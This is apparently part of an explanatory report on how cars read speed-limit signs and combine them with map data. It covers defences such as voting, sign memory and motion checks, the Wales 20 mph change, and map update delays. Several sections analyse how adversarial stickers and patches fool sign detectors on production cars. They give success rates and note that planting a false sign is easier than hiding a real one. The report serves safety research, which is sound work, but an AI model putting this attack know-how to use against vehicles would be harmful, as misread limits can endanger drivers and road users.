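Vision-language models, which process both images and text, can supply knowledge about signs without hand-written rules. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) had such a model describe each type of sign in a sentence, for example as a white sign with a red border and the number 50. A second model converted each description into a list of numbers. During training, a small classifier learned to produce image features close to the list for the correct sign. The classifier does not need the descriptions after training, so it runs as fast as an ordinary one.

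Accuracy rose by up to 13.2 percentage points on American signs under interfering light, such as sunlight or headlights. The largest gain on German signs was against artificial shadows, where one network improved from 61.4 to 73.9 percent. Against printed patches, which most resemble McAfee's tape, the four networks gained only 1.9 to 5.1 percentage points on German signs. Accuracy on clean German signs also rose, by 0.5 to 4.0 points, whereas the logical rules of Gürel and colleagues had reduced it. But the team generated the attacks against a different classifier, so attacks aimed at the new classifier might succeed more often.

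This method improves the camera reading but doesn't check it, because it leaves nothing in the car to compare with the classifier's output. A manufacturer could run a vision-language model while driving and use it to check whether a reading fits the scene. MohajerAnsari and colleagues chose training instead because they wanted a network small enough to run in real time.

### Genuine limits that the rules reject

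A rule that rarely rejects correct readings can still cause more errors than it prevents if misreadings are also rare. Suppose a car reads 10,000 signs and misreads 100 of them. A rule that catches 40 percent of the misreadings but rejects 1 percent of the correct readings prevents 40 errors and causes 99.

Plausibility rules are especially likely to reject genuine signs when a limit is new. In October 2026, Radio Prague International's *Na prvním úseku dálnice v ČR jezdí už rok řidiči* reported that drivers had been traveling at up to 150 km/h on a stretch of the Czech D3 motorway for a year. The normal limit there is 130 km/h, according to Novinky's *Na D3 můžou řidiči na Táborsku dál jezdit 150tkou*. *First Czech 150 km/h Motorway Section Raising Road Safety Questions*, from the European traffic-police network ROADPOL, explains that legislators had to amend the Road Traffic Act first.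 A filter based on the older law would therefore reject every genuine 150 km/h sign.

If the filter rejected a reading of 150, the car would keep 130 and might warn a driver who was legally doing 145. The higher limit applies only at certain times, so a map could not reliably correct the mistake, and the rejected reading would be the car's best evidence of the current limit. The signs have rotating panels that show 150, a crossed-out 150 or a blank gray surface. Operators in a control center display 150 only when the road is dry, visibility is good and traffic is flowing.

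Adding 150 to the national list would fix this but weaken the filter everywhere else. A single stroke in front of the number can make a 50 sign look like 150, and the list would no longer reject that reading in a town. A jump rule or a road-class rule that allows 150 only on motorways would still catch it. The manufacturer could also restrict 150 to the D3, but would have to keep the exception up to date.

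That may not be simple. Novinky's *Je stopadesátka na dálnici bezpečná?* reports that the Czech transport ministry will decide by the end of 2026 whether the limit stays. Frekvence 1's *Radek Mátl* (2026) reports that the head of the country's road directorate considers the trial a success but says a lack of money is holding back its extension. Stretches of the D11 and D1 motorways are next in line, so manufacturers may have to extend the exception to them, or delete it if the limit is dropped. The EU's requirement to offer yearly updates applies to maps and may not cover a list of permitted values stored in the camera software.

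## Checking a sign across many video frames

A plausibility rule can judge a reading from a single image, but a car usually photographs a sign dozens of times as it approaches. The cars tested by Wang and colleagues could detect a sign from about 50 meters away. Over that distance, a camera that takes 20 images per second captures 36 images at 100 km/h and 72 at 50 km/h. The car can compare the readings from these images without an extra sensor.

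### Tracking, voting and accumulated confidence

The tracking software first has to establish which readings belong to the same sign. It draws a box around each detected sign, predicts where the box will be in the next frame, and links it to the detected box that best fits the prediction. The resulting series of boxes, each with a reading, is called a track. If a truck hides the sign for a few frames, the tracker keeps the track open in case the sign reappears. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020), a paper on detecting attacks against car cameras, describes how a tracker deletes a track only after a set number of frames without a match. Trackers typically keep an unmatched track for three seconds at most, according to Wang and colleagues.

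The simplest way to combine the readings in a track is a majority vote. Suppose the camera misreads a sign in 20 percent of frames, always as the same wrong number, and the errors are independent. Over 11 frames, the wrong number wins if it appears at least six times:

P(wrong) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(11−k), for k = 6 to 11

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 11. The result is about 1.2 percent, so the vote removes most of the errors. But if a sticker makes the camera misread the sign in 80 percent of frames, the same formula gives a 98.8 percent chance that the wrong number wins. Voting favors the more common reading, so it suppresses occasional errors but strengthens the effect of a sticker that fools the camera in most frames.

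McAfee's tape test measured what the car displayed rather than what the camera read in each frame, so the 58 percent success rate already includes the effect of any voting in the Mobileye system.

A vote gives a doubtful reading as much weight as a confident one. Software can avoid this by combining the confidence of each reading. If one frame makes 35 four times as likely as 85, the odds are 4 to 1. A second, independent frame of the same quality raises them to 16 to 1, and after four such frames they are 256 to 1. The software can accept the number once the odds pass a threshold, such as 99 to 1, so it needs fewer frames for a clear sign than for a blurred one. As with the vote, the calculation is only correct if the frames are independent.

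### Errors that repeat from frame to frame

Errors tend to repeat across real frames because the frames show the same sign through the same lens in nearly the same light. Dirt on the lens, low sun or a sticker on the sign can spoil every frame. Suppose the camera misreads 15 percent of signs in every frame and the other 85 percent in about 6 percent of frames, which averages to the 20 percent error rate. A vote over 11 frames corrects nearly all the occasional errors but none of the constant ones, so the car still misreads about 15 percent of signs, rather than the 1.2 percent expected if errors were independent.

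In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues measured how much voting helps with more realistic errors. They took 1,307 series of images from a German benchmark, each showing a sign as a car approached it, and added artificial rain, darkness, dirt and six other disturbances. Most disturbances stayed the same throughout a series. They tested the software on sequences of ten images and took a new vote after each image, with ties going to the most recent reading.

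The classifier misread 7.89 percent of the single images. Voting reduced the error rate to 5.57 percent on average and to 3.69 percent at the tenth image. Part of the improvement at the tenth image came from the sign looking larger by then, which made single readings more accurate. If the errors had been independent, a vote over ten images would have been wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time.

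A vote doesn't indicate how far the car should trust the result. Groß and colleagues therefore added an uncertainty wrapper, a separate model that estimates the probability that the reading is wrong without looking inside the classifier. It uses a decision tree to sort situations by conditions such as rain or darkness, and bases its estimate on how often the classifier failed in similar situations in a separate set of images. The new version also considers four properties of the series:

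- the share of readings that agree with the vote
- the number of images so far
- the number of different readings
- the total confidence of the readings that agree with the vote

The team evaluated the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The score was 0.0661 for single images with the older wrapper, 0.0498 when the team added voting, and 0.0356 with voting and the new wrapper. Multiplying the error probabilities of the individual frames, as if they were independent, gave 0.0490 and made the system far too confident.

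The new wrapper gave its lowest estimate, a 0.72 percent chance of error, in 65.9 percent of cases. The team calculated that figure as an upper bound with 99.9 percent confidence. A manufacturer could use such estimates to decide when the car should put a question mark next to the limit, or when cruise control should wait for the driver to confirm it. However, the team did not test altered signs. If a sticker caused the same wrong reading in every frame, the readings would agree perfectly, and the wrapper would probably give a low chance of error.

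### Signs that stay in memory

Some cars keep a detected sign in memory for much longer than a tracker does. Wang and colleagues found this while investigating why attacks that had worked in the laboratory failed on real cars. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. They then drove past the place where the sign had been and watched the display.

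The three cars that could read speed limits displayed the limit in every run, whatever the delay. One of them also recognized stop signs and kept displaying the stop sign until the car had passed the sign's location. The fourth car recognized only stop signs and lost the detection within 20 seconds. The team called the long memory spatial memorization because it ends based on the car's position rather than the time since the last detection.

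This design helps when a car in slow traffic sees a sign briefly and then spends half a minute behind a truck before it reaches the place where the new limit starts. European rules also require a car to recognize a sign after an unobstructed view of only one second, so the car has to retain what it saw if something then blocks the view.

Memory also changes how hard it is to attack the system. Suppose the car has several separate moments at which it could detect and store a sign, and stores it after a single detection. To hide a real sign, an attacker has to succeed at every moment. If p_i is the chance of success at moment i and the moments are independent, then

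P(hidden) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n

To invent a sign, the attacker needs only one success. The attack fails only if it fails at every moment, which has probability (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_n), so

P(invented) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_n)

If the car looks for a sign at 20 moments during its approach, a patch with a 90 percent chance of hiding the sign at each moment has only a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of hiding it for the whole approach. An image with a 10 percent chance of being mistaken for a sign at each moment has an 88 percent chance of putting a false sign into the car's memory.

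These figures are extremes because they assume the moments of an approach are independent, and they are no more independent than the frames in a vote. If an attack works either throughout an approach or not at all, the 90 percent patch hides the sign on 90 percent of approaches, and the 10 percent image produces a false sign on 10 percent. Real attacks probably fall between these two cases.

A manufacturer can make false signs harder to plant by requiring several detections before the car stores anything. The cost is that real signs become easier to hide, as the same example shows:

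| Detections needed, out of 20 moments | 90% patch hides the sign | 10% image invents a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 88% |
| 2 | 39% | 61% |
| 3 | 68% | 32% |
| 5 | 96% | 4% |

No threshold protects well against both attacks. As with jump rules, a manufacturer could be stricter about increases than about lower limits.

### The attacks on four production cars

Wang and colleagues tested patches on real cars using three published attacks: RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None of the earlier teams had released their code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks with advice from their inventors. Because a car's software is secret, they designed the patches against two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested whether the patches also worked on the cars. Three attacks and two detectors gave six patches for each type of sign. One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized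 only speed limit signs and one recognized both, which made five pairs of car and sign type, and 30 combinations with the six patches.

Only two of these succeeded, for an overall success rate of 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent on unfamiliar detectors in the original papers. FTE had worked against a production car in its original paper, but it failed on all four here. The successful patches, one from RP2 and one from SIB, worked in all three runs on the car that recognized both types of sign. RP2's success rate against unfamiliar detectors in its original paper was only 18.9 percent, so at least one production car was easier to fool than the laboratory software.

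Three runs are too few to give a precise success rate. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate could be as low as 37 percent after three successes in three runs, and as high as 63 percent after three failures. The team calculated that the overall result was statistically significant. They said that many more runs per patch would have taken at least ten hours, and the light would have changed in that time. Maps are unlikely to have influenced the results, because the signs were only temporarily on the roof of a parking garage.

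The team estimated that their tests represented at least 33.2 percent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. To keep the four models they tested anonymous, they named five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. The estimate is probably too high because it counts every car the five brands sold, although the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

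It is also unclear how much of the failure is due to memory. All six stop-sign patches failed on the car that forgot stop signs within 20 seconds, while two of the six worked on the car that remembered them. If memory were the main protection, the opposite would be more likely. Differences between the cars' detectors must have mattered too.

### Older attacks recalculated

Attack papers usually report the average share of frames in which an attack works, but this average can be misleading if the car remembers signs it has seen. Suppose a patch never hides the sign in the first half of the approach but always hides it in the second. The average is 50 percent, yet the attack always fails because the car stores the sign in the first half. An image that the car mistakes for a sign only in the second half has the same average, but that attack always succeeds.

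Wang and colleagues therefore proposed two measures that cover the whole approach. They divide the detection distance d into n stretches and measure the success rate in each one, h_i for hiding and a_i for inventing a sign:

SysHA = Π h_i^(d / (n v t))

SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − a_i)^(d / (n v t))

The symbol Π means that the terms for all n stretches are multiplied together. The car's speed is v, and t is the shortest time it needs to store a sign. The car travels v × t meters in that time, so it has d / (v t) opportunities to store the sign during the approach. The exponent divides these opportunities evenly among the stretches.

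The team also proved that SysAA is at least as high as SysHA whenever the success rates in each stretch are the same. With five moments and a 50 percent success rate at each, the attacker hides a sign 3.1 percent of the time and invents one 96.9 percent of the time.

They then printed the three hiding attacks for stop signs and measured them outdoors at distances of up to 30 meters. The table gives the results for a detector that the attacker knows, and the average for six other detectors:

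| Attack | Known detector, average of frames | Known detector, whole approach | Other detectors, average of frames | Other detectors, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 did badly against the known detector because it worked in only 10 percent of frames between 5 and 10 meters from the sign, although it was almost perfect beyond 20 meters. The average for the other detectors over the whole approach was 12.6 percent, which is much closer to the 6.67 percent measured on the cars than the frame average of 39.1 percent.

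The agreement should be read cautiously because the result depends heavily on t. The experiments showed only that one second was enough for a car to store a sign, so the team averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds. For RP2 at 30 mph, the formula gives 15 percent if the car needs a full second but 2 percent if it needs half a second. The formula also treats the moments as independent. The general conclusion that an attack with gaps is much weaker than its average suggests is more reliable than the exact percentages.

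Memory also reverses the ranking of attacks. Averaged over frames, SIB's method for hiding a stop sign was about three times as successful against the known detector as its method for inventing one. Over the whole approach, however, inventing a sign succeeded 87.6 percent of the time and hiding one 45.1 percent. Against other detectors, inventing succeeded 64.2 percent of the time and hiding 12.4 percent. A refinement that combined separate patterns for long and short distances raised the frame average for inventing a sign from below 70 to above 80 percent. It raised the success rate over the whole approach only from 98.2 to 100 percent, because the simpler version was already nearly certain to succeed at least once.

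This may help explain why the AI-generated sign images of 2025 worked so well on production cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports moving each car away between runs to clear its memory, so one run could not influence the next. But a single detection within a run may have been enough for the attack to succeed.

The car has to detect a fake stop sign early enough to brake, so a single late detection isn't enough. In a simulation by the same team, a self-driving car stopped for the new images in all ten runs but never for images from older attacks. The older images only worked at short range. One fooled the detector from about 15 meters, compared with 30 meters for the new design. A false speed limit can appear much later and still have its full effect, since the limit only starts at the sign.

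### Checking how an object moves

Voting and memory use the content of a track, but a defense can also use its shape. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (2023), by Man, Muller and colleagues, describes PercepGuard, a defense that checks whether an object moves in a way that fits its class. For example, a pedestrian on the sidewalk usually appears as a tall, narrow box that drifts toward the edge of the image as the car approaches, while another car ahead stays near the center.

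PercepGuard uses only the boxes, not the image inside them. For each frame, a small neural network receives the box's position, height and width and updates a summary of the track. It then predicts the object's class from that summary. If the prediction differs from the detector's output after a minimum number of frames, the system raises an alarm. Five frames, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second, are enough.

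On real driving videos, PercepGuard raised a false alarm for 5 percent of unaltered objects and caught over 99 percent of attacks that made the detector mistake a car for a person. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) describes an outside test on 147 altered sequences, where PercepGuard's F1 score was 0.781. This score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.

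Man and colleagues also mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a truck, or projected images onto the truck, and followed it in another car. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks, including every stop sign that the detector recognized on the truck. Like a speed sticker on a truck, these signs did not grow in the image as real signs do when a car approaches. In the two attacks it missed, the truck showed a picture of a person and both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

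These tests provide little evidence about how well the check works against attackers who prepare for it. Detection fell to 86 percent when the attacker also manipulated the boxes. *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of drones and other systems that follow a target, reports a detection rate of only 2.8 percent for an attack designed to keep the motion plausible.

PercepGuard cannot tell one speed limit from another, because it uses broad classes such as vehicle, pedestrian and traffic sign, and a 35 mph sign moves through the image exactly as an 85 mph sign does. It could reject a speed sticker on a truck, but not a roadside sign altered with tape. It also cannot find a hidden sign, which leaves no boxes to examine. Its 5 percent false-alarm rate would be high for a car that passes hundreds of objects on a drive, and the team recommends sending a warning to the driving software instead of ignoring the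 object.

More recent designs add other comparisons. PhySense, by Yu, Li and colleagues, also tries to correct a wrong class instead of only raising an alarm. *AD$^2$* (2026) proposes a detector that learns what normal driving looks like in overlapping views from several cameras and in successive images. An attack on one camera could make its view differ from the others, but tape on a sign probably would not, because every camera would record the same altered number.

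*SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, concludes that tracking and motion prediction can also amplify detection errors. It describes an attack that disrupts an object's track by making its detected class keep changing. Signs could have a similar problem. If the software started a new track whenever the number it read changed, it would never collect enough readings for a meaningful vote.

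### Wrong values that outlive the evidence

A car that stores sign readings can keep a wrong value much longer than the glare or blur that caused it, whereas without memory a misreading in a single frame disappears as soon as the next frame is correct. If the car displays the value as it passes the supposed sign, and the next real sign is 2 kilometers away, a driver at 80 km/h sees the wrong limit for 90 seconds, even though the evidence for it may have lasted less than one second.

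Memory also makes false signs more likely, because an error in a single frame can be stored. Suppose a roadside advertisement has a 0.1 percent chance per frame of being mistaken for a speed-limit sign and stays in view for 60 frames. If one detection is enough to store a sign and the errors are independent, the chance of storing a false sign is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or 5.8 percent. Requiring three detections reduces it to about 0.003 percent. The stricter rule makes no difference if the advertisement looks like a sign from every angle.

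If a car misreads a sign and then reads it correctly, the number it ends up with depends on whether new readings replace stored ones. Wang and colleagues did not test altered numbers, so they could not establish which rule the cars follow. If the car keeps the first number it stored, a sticker only has to cause a misreading from far away, where the sign looks small and is hard to read. If later readings replace earlier ones, the sticker has to cause a misreading close to the sign, where the camera has its best view. Replacing the number is probably safer for accidental errors, since Groß and colleagues found that readings improve as the sign gets larger. But a misreading in the last few frames would then override all the correct ones before it.

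A car could also use the absence of a sign as evidence. If it has a clear view of the place where it stored a sign and repeatedly detects nothing there, the sign may never have existed. The three cars with long memories kept the limit even after the sign had been out of sight for a minute. To delete limits safely, the software would have to distinguish an empty roadside from a truck blocking the view. Otherwise, it would also delete the real signs that the memory is meant to preserve.

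Even then, the car would only be checking whether a sign is there. A sign altered with tape is still in place when the car arrives, and the car reads the same wrong number in every new frame. To detect that error, the car needs information that does not come from the sign's appearance.

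## Speed limits stored in maps, and how they go wrong

Tape, dirt or glare on a sign when the car passes cannot change the limit stored in the map. But that limit may be wrong if the observation or document it came from was wrong, or if the authorities have changed the limit since. How well a map can reveal a misread sign therefore depends on what the map maker recorded and how quickly changes reach the car.

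### What a map stores

Digital maps divide roads into segments, usually from one junction to the next, and attach a speed limit to each segment. Where the limit changes between junctions, the map maker splits the segment or records how far along it the new limit starts. The same stretch can have several limits, so the record needs more than a number. An invented entry for a British country road with a school might contain:

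| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Place | Segment 4711, from 0 to 240 meters |
| Direction | Northbound |
| Value | 60 mph |
| Vehicle class | Cars without a trailer (50 mph with one) |
| Condition | 40 mph on school days from 8:15 to 9:00 |
| Origin | Implicit: the national limit for this type of road |
| Confidence | High, last confirmed in March 2026 |

OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit, similarly stores the main speed limit under the label "maxspeed" and has further labels for direction, vehicle class and conditions.

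If a country lowers the default limit on all its country roads, a map maker who recorded which limits are implicit can find the affected segments and change them together. Otherwise, if the map stores just the number, such as 60, the map maker has to check each segment, because some of those limits may come from individual orders that remain in force.

A confidence label lets the car's software give less weight to a limit that nobody has confirmed for years. Even a detailed record for each direction cannot describe a road whose lanes have different limits. Van der Laan and colleagues point out that this matters for systems that steer, because UN Regulation 171 requires them to aim for the limit in the car's own lane.

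### How a new limit reaches the car

Map makers learn about new limits from survey vehicles, customers' cars, official records and users' reports. Frank (2026) reports in *How Does Google Maps Know The Speed Limit* that Google uses AI to combine its Street View photographs with the user's location. A limit taken from photographs cannot be newer than the last photograph of the road.

Official documents can be faster, but the map maker still has to apply them to the right streets. In 2021 the Welsh town of Llanelli trialled a 20 mph limit, and a user of the forum run by HERE, a large map supplier, complained about how its map showed the change. A HERE moderator suggested that the company might have updated its data shortly before the council finished putting up signs. Archer (2021), in *Incorrect speed limit changes in Llanelli*, replied that all the signs were in place. According to Archer,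 HERE had left the limit unchanged in the trial area and lowered it in large areas to the south, outside the trial.

The map maker then checks the change and releases it, but a carmaker or navigation company usually has to publish it too. In *The speed limits for the Zurich area are outdated*, Colombo (2024) describes submitting a correction to HERE on 10 March 2024. A moderator replied the next day that HERE would release it soon but had no influence over when customers such as carmakers published it, which could take "between weeks and months". Garmin told the BBC in 2023 that it updated the street maps in its automotive devices up to twice a year (BBC, *20mph*).

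Finally, the car has to receive the update. Some cars download it, while owners of others have to copy it to a memory card. Volvo Cars' *Road Sign Information limitations* lists outdated map data and a missing internet connection among the reasons the speed-limit display may not work properly. In some markets, the function works only in combination with map data. Even a car that gets the yearly updates EU law requires can have limits more than a year old.

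A simple formula shows how these delays add up. Suppose a share c of all limits changes each year, a change takes L years to get into a released update, and the car receives an update every U years. The average share of outdated limits is then about

c × (L + U/2)

The NDS Association, an industry group that develops a map data format, claims that about 10 percent of European speed limits change each year. If changes take three months to get into an update, a car with yearly updates has outdated limits on an average of 0.10 × (0.25 + 0.5), or 7.5 percent, of roads. With quarterly updates, the figure is 3.75 percent. After five years without an update, about 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵) of limits would be outdated if all were equally likely to change, though in reality some change repeatedly and others never do.

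The 10 percent claim comes from an association that promotes frequent map updates, and the association doesn't specify whether the figure refers to signs, roads or distance. At a rate of 2 percent, yearly updates would leave only 1.5 percent of limits outdated. The association also says its members are convinced that cameras alone cannot meet the EU's 90 percent requirement, although Mobileye claims its own cameras can.

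### Errors that a camera can and cannot correct

A camera can correct an outdated map limit wherever there is a legible sign. But when the authorities remove a limit, they may leave nothing for the camera to read. The lack of a sign does not prove the map wrong, because a limit can continue for a long way without another sign. *Vorausschauendes Fahren lässt sich nicht deaktivieren* (Boni17, 2025), an anecdote from a German owners' forum, describes a 2024 Volkswagen that braked for a 60 km/h limit on a country road more than three years after the limit was removed.

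The same problem arises when a trip starts inside a zone. Colombo, who lives in a 30 km/h zone, reported that the car assumed a limit of 50 km/h after leaving home and changed to 30 after five minutes or at the first sign. This is also an anecdote, but it illustrates a basic weakness of cameras, since a car that starts inside a zone may never pass the sign at its entrance.

A map can store the right limit but start it at the wrong point. The camera corrects the error at the sign, but a car that slows down in advance reacts to the map before the camera can see the sign. In *Car mapping*, an anecdote from a British cycling forum, mrmo (2025) describes a village where the limit drops from 50 to 30 and, a few hundred meters later, to 20. The car started to brake from 50 toward 20, stopped braking at the 30 sign, and braked again at the 20 sign. The map may have placed the 20 limit too early,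 though the owner did not know the cause.

A camera can also correct a limit that the map has assigned to the wrong direction, because it normally sees only the signs facing the car. Errors about the vehicle class are harder to correct. Britain's national-limit sign has no number, and on a single carriageway it means 60 mph for a car but 50 mph for a car towing a trailer, so the car has to detect the trailer to display the right limit. Volvo warns that its cars may mistake certain bike carriers connected to the trailer socket for a trailer and display the wrong limit.

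If the map has no limit for a road, the car can use one the camera reads from a sign, or else it has to assume a default. Thatcham's Al-Ani told Hyde that the Tesla did badly in the countryside, where its map data were poorer. It also had problems with LED signs, which are difficult for both cameras and maps. A map can record that a road has electronic signs and the highest limit they may show, but not the current limit. If the camera misreads that limit, an ordinary map can only help rule out values the sign never shows.

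A roadworks limit is usually missing from the map at first, but it can also stay in the map too long. A survey vehicle that passes during the work may record the temporary limit as permanent, and after the crew has removed the signs, the camera has no sign to read that would correct the error.

A car's copy of the map can also be wrong when the supplier's current data are right. In *Incorrect Speed Limits causes accidents*, a thread on HERE's forum, a Volkswagen owner reports that the displayed limit switched between 70 and 60 mph at the same places on every trip. HERE's database had 70 for the whole road, and there were no 60 signs, yet Volkswagen blamed the map data. The car may have had an older map release or looked up the wrong road. The account is an anecdote, but it shows why checking the supplier's website is not enough to find the cause of an error.

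### Wales changes its default limit

On 17 September 2023, Wales lowered the default limit from 30 to 20 mph on restricted roads, which are mostly residential streets with lampposts no more than 200 yards apart. The BBC put the affected length at about 7,700 of the country's nearly 22,000 miles of road. Any map without the update therefore showed too high a limit on about 35 percent of the network.

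Map makers knew the date of the change well in advance but had no complete list of the roads. *Councils not ready with 20mph maps as change to default limit nears* (Clark, 2023) reported that in July many councils had still not put their maps on the official portal, and some had not even begun public consultation. The portal's map, *Exceptions to 20mph default speed limits* (DataMapWales), mainly shows roads that stayed at 30 mph. Only some authorities added roads with a 20 mph limit, and the map leaves out part-time 20 mph limits. Two days after the change, someone asked the Welsh Government for a map of all the roads that were now 20 mph. The government replied in October that it did not hold one (*ATISN 19035*, 2023).

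A map maker could have changed every 30 mph limit to 20 mph and then restored the known exceptions. The BBC reported that about 3 percent of 30 mph roads would keep their limit, so even without restoring any exceptions, the map would have had the wrong limit for only about 240 miles of road instead of 7,700.

Those errors would also have been safer, because the stored limit would have been too low, and easier to correct, because the exempt roads have 30 mph signs that a camera can read. But the 20 mph roads have no repeater signs, as Welsh Government's *Introducing default 20mph speed limits* explains. A car with an old map that starts its trip on one of these roads may not pass any sign that would correct the stored limit.

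The fastest update came from volunteers who edit the map in the navigation app Waze. They coordinated the work in a thread started by Martin, *Wales change from 30mph to 20mph speed limits*. They found that three councils were missing from the official map, and one council then emailed a list of its exceptions. Some volunteers began editing on the Friday before the change. Waze was due to take a snapshot of the map at 6 a.m. on Saturday and process it for 16 hours, so the new limits could be in the app early on Sunday, the day the law took effect. One volunteer published a list of streets still set to 30 and warned against changing them all without checking.

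Commercial data took longer. Trimble Maps' *When will CoPilot include new speed limits in Wales* gives 5 October, 18 days after the change, as the release date for the new limits in its CoPilot navigation software. The limits were part of a regular quarterly release, so a change made shortly after that release could have taken about three months to appear. Trimble also warned that the data might need additions later.

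Some limits stayed wrong for much longer. At least a year after the change, the operator of a speeding-detection system found that OpenStreetMap still listed Quarella Road in Bridgend as 30 mph, while the official map listed it as 20 mph. In the discussion that followed, *Updating Wales Speed Limit changes for maxspeed*, a volunteer replied that someone had updated many roads at the time, but that the rest would need checking on the spot. Copyright prevented volunteers from copying the official map.

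None of these dates shows when cars began to use the new limits. In Nation.Cymru's *Drivers 'risk fines' as old sat navs miss Wales' 20mph zones* (2025), the price-comparison site MoneySuperMarket warned that many factory-fitted systems relied on memory cards or software that did not update automatically. It also pointed out that speeding offenses in north Wales had risen from 62,742 in 2023 to 97,088 in 2024. The rise is weak evidence that outdated maps were to blame, because the lower limit applied for only three and a half months of 2023 and the police had said they would focus on education for the first 12 months.

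In Senedd's *WQ95758 (e) Tabled on 10/02/2025* (2025), a written answer to a member of the Welsh parliament, the transport secretary said that the government supplied information on speed limit changes but could not control when navigation companies used it. The transport secretary added that drivers who saw streetlights should assume a limit of 20 mph unless signs showed otherwise.

Some limits have changed again. In July 2024 the government gave authorities new guidance on which roads could return to 30 mph, and each return requires a separate legal order. Map makers can no longer follow a single rule and have to find these roads one by one. If they miss one, the stored limit will be too low, but the camera can correct it if it reads the new signs.

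A smaller, more recent change in England suggests that delays of several months are still possible. Fairford in Gloucestershire added a 20 mph section in the town center and extended the 30 mph limit farther out. About six months later, rkjm30 wrote in *Speed limit database update* that an MG Cyberster's behavior there led them to conclude that the car combined sign recognition with a stored database. This is one owner's inference, but it would be hard to draw unless the car still had some of the old limits.

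### Evidence of harm

When cruise control follows the perceived limit, a wrong map can make the car brake or speed. Thatcham warns that an implausible limit can cause harsh braking or acceleration. Bosch's *Connected speed limit information* claims that conventional navigation maps are frequently outdated and cause unnecessary braking, but Bosch sells a service meant to solve this problem. Evidence that such errors have injured anyone is much harder to find.

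*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, filed in 2023 with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, covers Tesla's supervised self-driving software, then called FSD Beta. One of the problems was how the car adjusted its speed in certain variable-speed zones. The report attributes this to detected signs and the driver's chosen speed offset, so it isn't evidence against speed limits stored in maps.

Owners have also complained to the regulator about wrong speed limits, but nobody has verified their complaints. In VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11707327*, the owner of a 2026 GMC Sierra EV reports that adaptive cruise control repeatedly treated 35 mph zones as having much higher limits, such as 75 mph. The owner could not tell whether the error came from a misread sign or from GPS data. The complaint lists no injuries or deaths. In VinDecoder's *2026 Tesla Model Y Vehicle Speed Control Complaint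 (#11695535)*, another owner reports that the car treated a 20 mph neighborhood as a 25 mph zone and broke the limit even in its slowest driving profile, because the self-driving software had no manual speed setting.

A German lawsuit has the same gap. In a court document published by the Bavarian legal database Gesetze Bayern (2022), a buyer complained that cruise control considerably reduced its set speed without warning. The buyer no longer dared to use it for fear that sudden braking would cause an accident. The workshop had cleaned and recalibrated several cameras and installed an update, which suggests that the cameras were at least as likely a cause as the map.

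Wrong map limits may cause harm despite the lack of confirmed cases. A driver sees only the perceived limit, not the camera reading and map limit behind it, so an owner's complaint can rarely identify the source of the error. Investigators could identify it if the car recorded both values and the map version.

### Official digital records of speed limits

Map makers would have to find fewer changes themselves if authorities published every limit as data. EU Regulation 2022/670, a revised regulation on real-time traffic information, has applied since 1 January 2025. Van der Laan and colleagues explain that it requires access to speed-limit data through national access points, online portals run for each member state. The data must be in DATEX II, a European format for traffic information, or TN-ITS, which is designed to pass changes in road data from authorities to map makers.

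Under the regulation, navigation and traffic services must use the official limits once the data reach a minimum quality. TISA, the industry association that published van der Laan and colleagues' guideline, has been developing a five-star rating to help define that minimum, and expected a first version in early 2025.

Britain is creating a digital version of traffic regulation orders, the legal documents authorities use to set speed limits, parking restrictions and one-way streets. The Department for Transport's *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025) describes a central store that anyone can use for free. Each entry is a machine-readable extract, not the legal order itself, so an error in it does not change the limit on the road.

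Entries for completed orders must include the date the order takes legal effect, according to the Department for Transport's *A Tour of the Data Model*. A map maker could therefore send a new limit to cars in advance and have them switch to it on that date. But if the council puts up the signs earlier or later, the camera and the map will disagree until both the signs and the map have changed.

Publication is still voluntary. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for a duty to publish, but the government must first pass detailed rules. TransportXtra's *Open letter calls for certainty on D-TROs* reports that the industry first expected the duty in July 2025, then in October, then in 2026. AppyWay, which sells software for the orders, says in *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* that the rules had still not gone before Parliament on 29 September 2026. Councils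 will have about 12 weeks to comply once the rules pass. The government has promised each highway authority in England £37,000 toward the cost.

Old limits may be missing from the store for years. Simon Morgan of the software company Buchanan Computing, quoted in Highways Magazine, warned that it would contain only new and changed orders because there was no funding to digitize existing ones. Councils can spend the £37,000 flexibly, but AppyWay says the duty covers only new orders. A map maker could learn about changes from the store but would still need another source for unchanged limits.

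The duty will also apply only in England, as the Department for Transport's *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* explains, so it would not have solved the problem in Wales. Even a complete store of English orders would leave out many ordinary streets, because a restricted road has a 30 mph limit under national law if it has streetlights, without an order of its own. Map makers therefore need to know where the streetlights are to work out the limit on these roads.

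## Knowing which road the car is on

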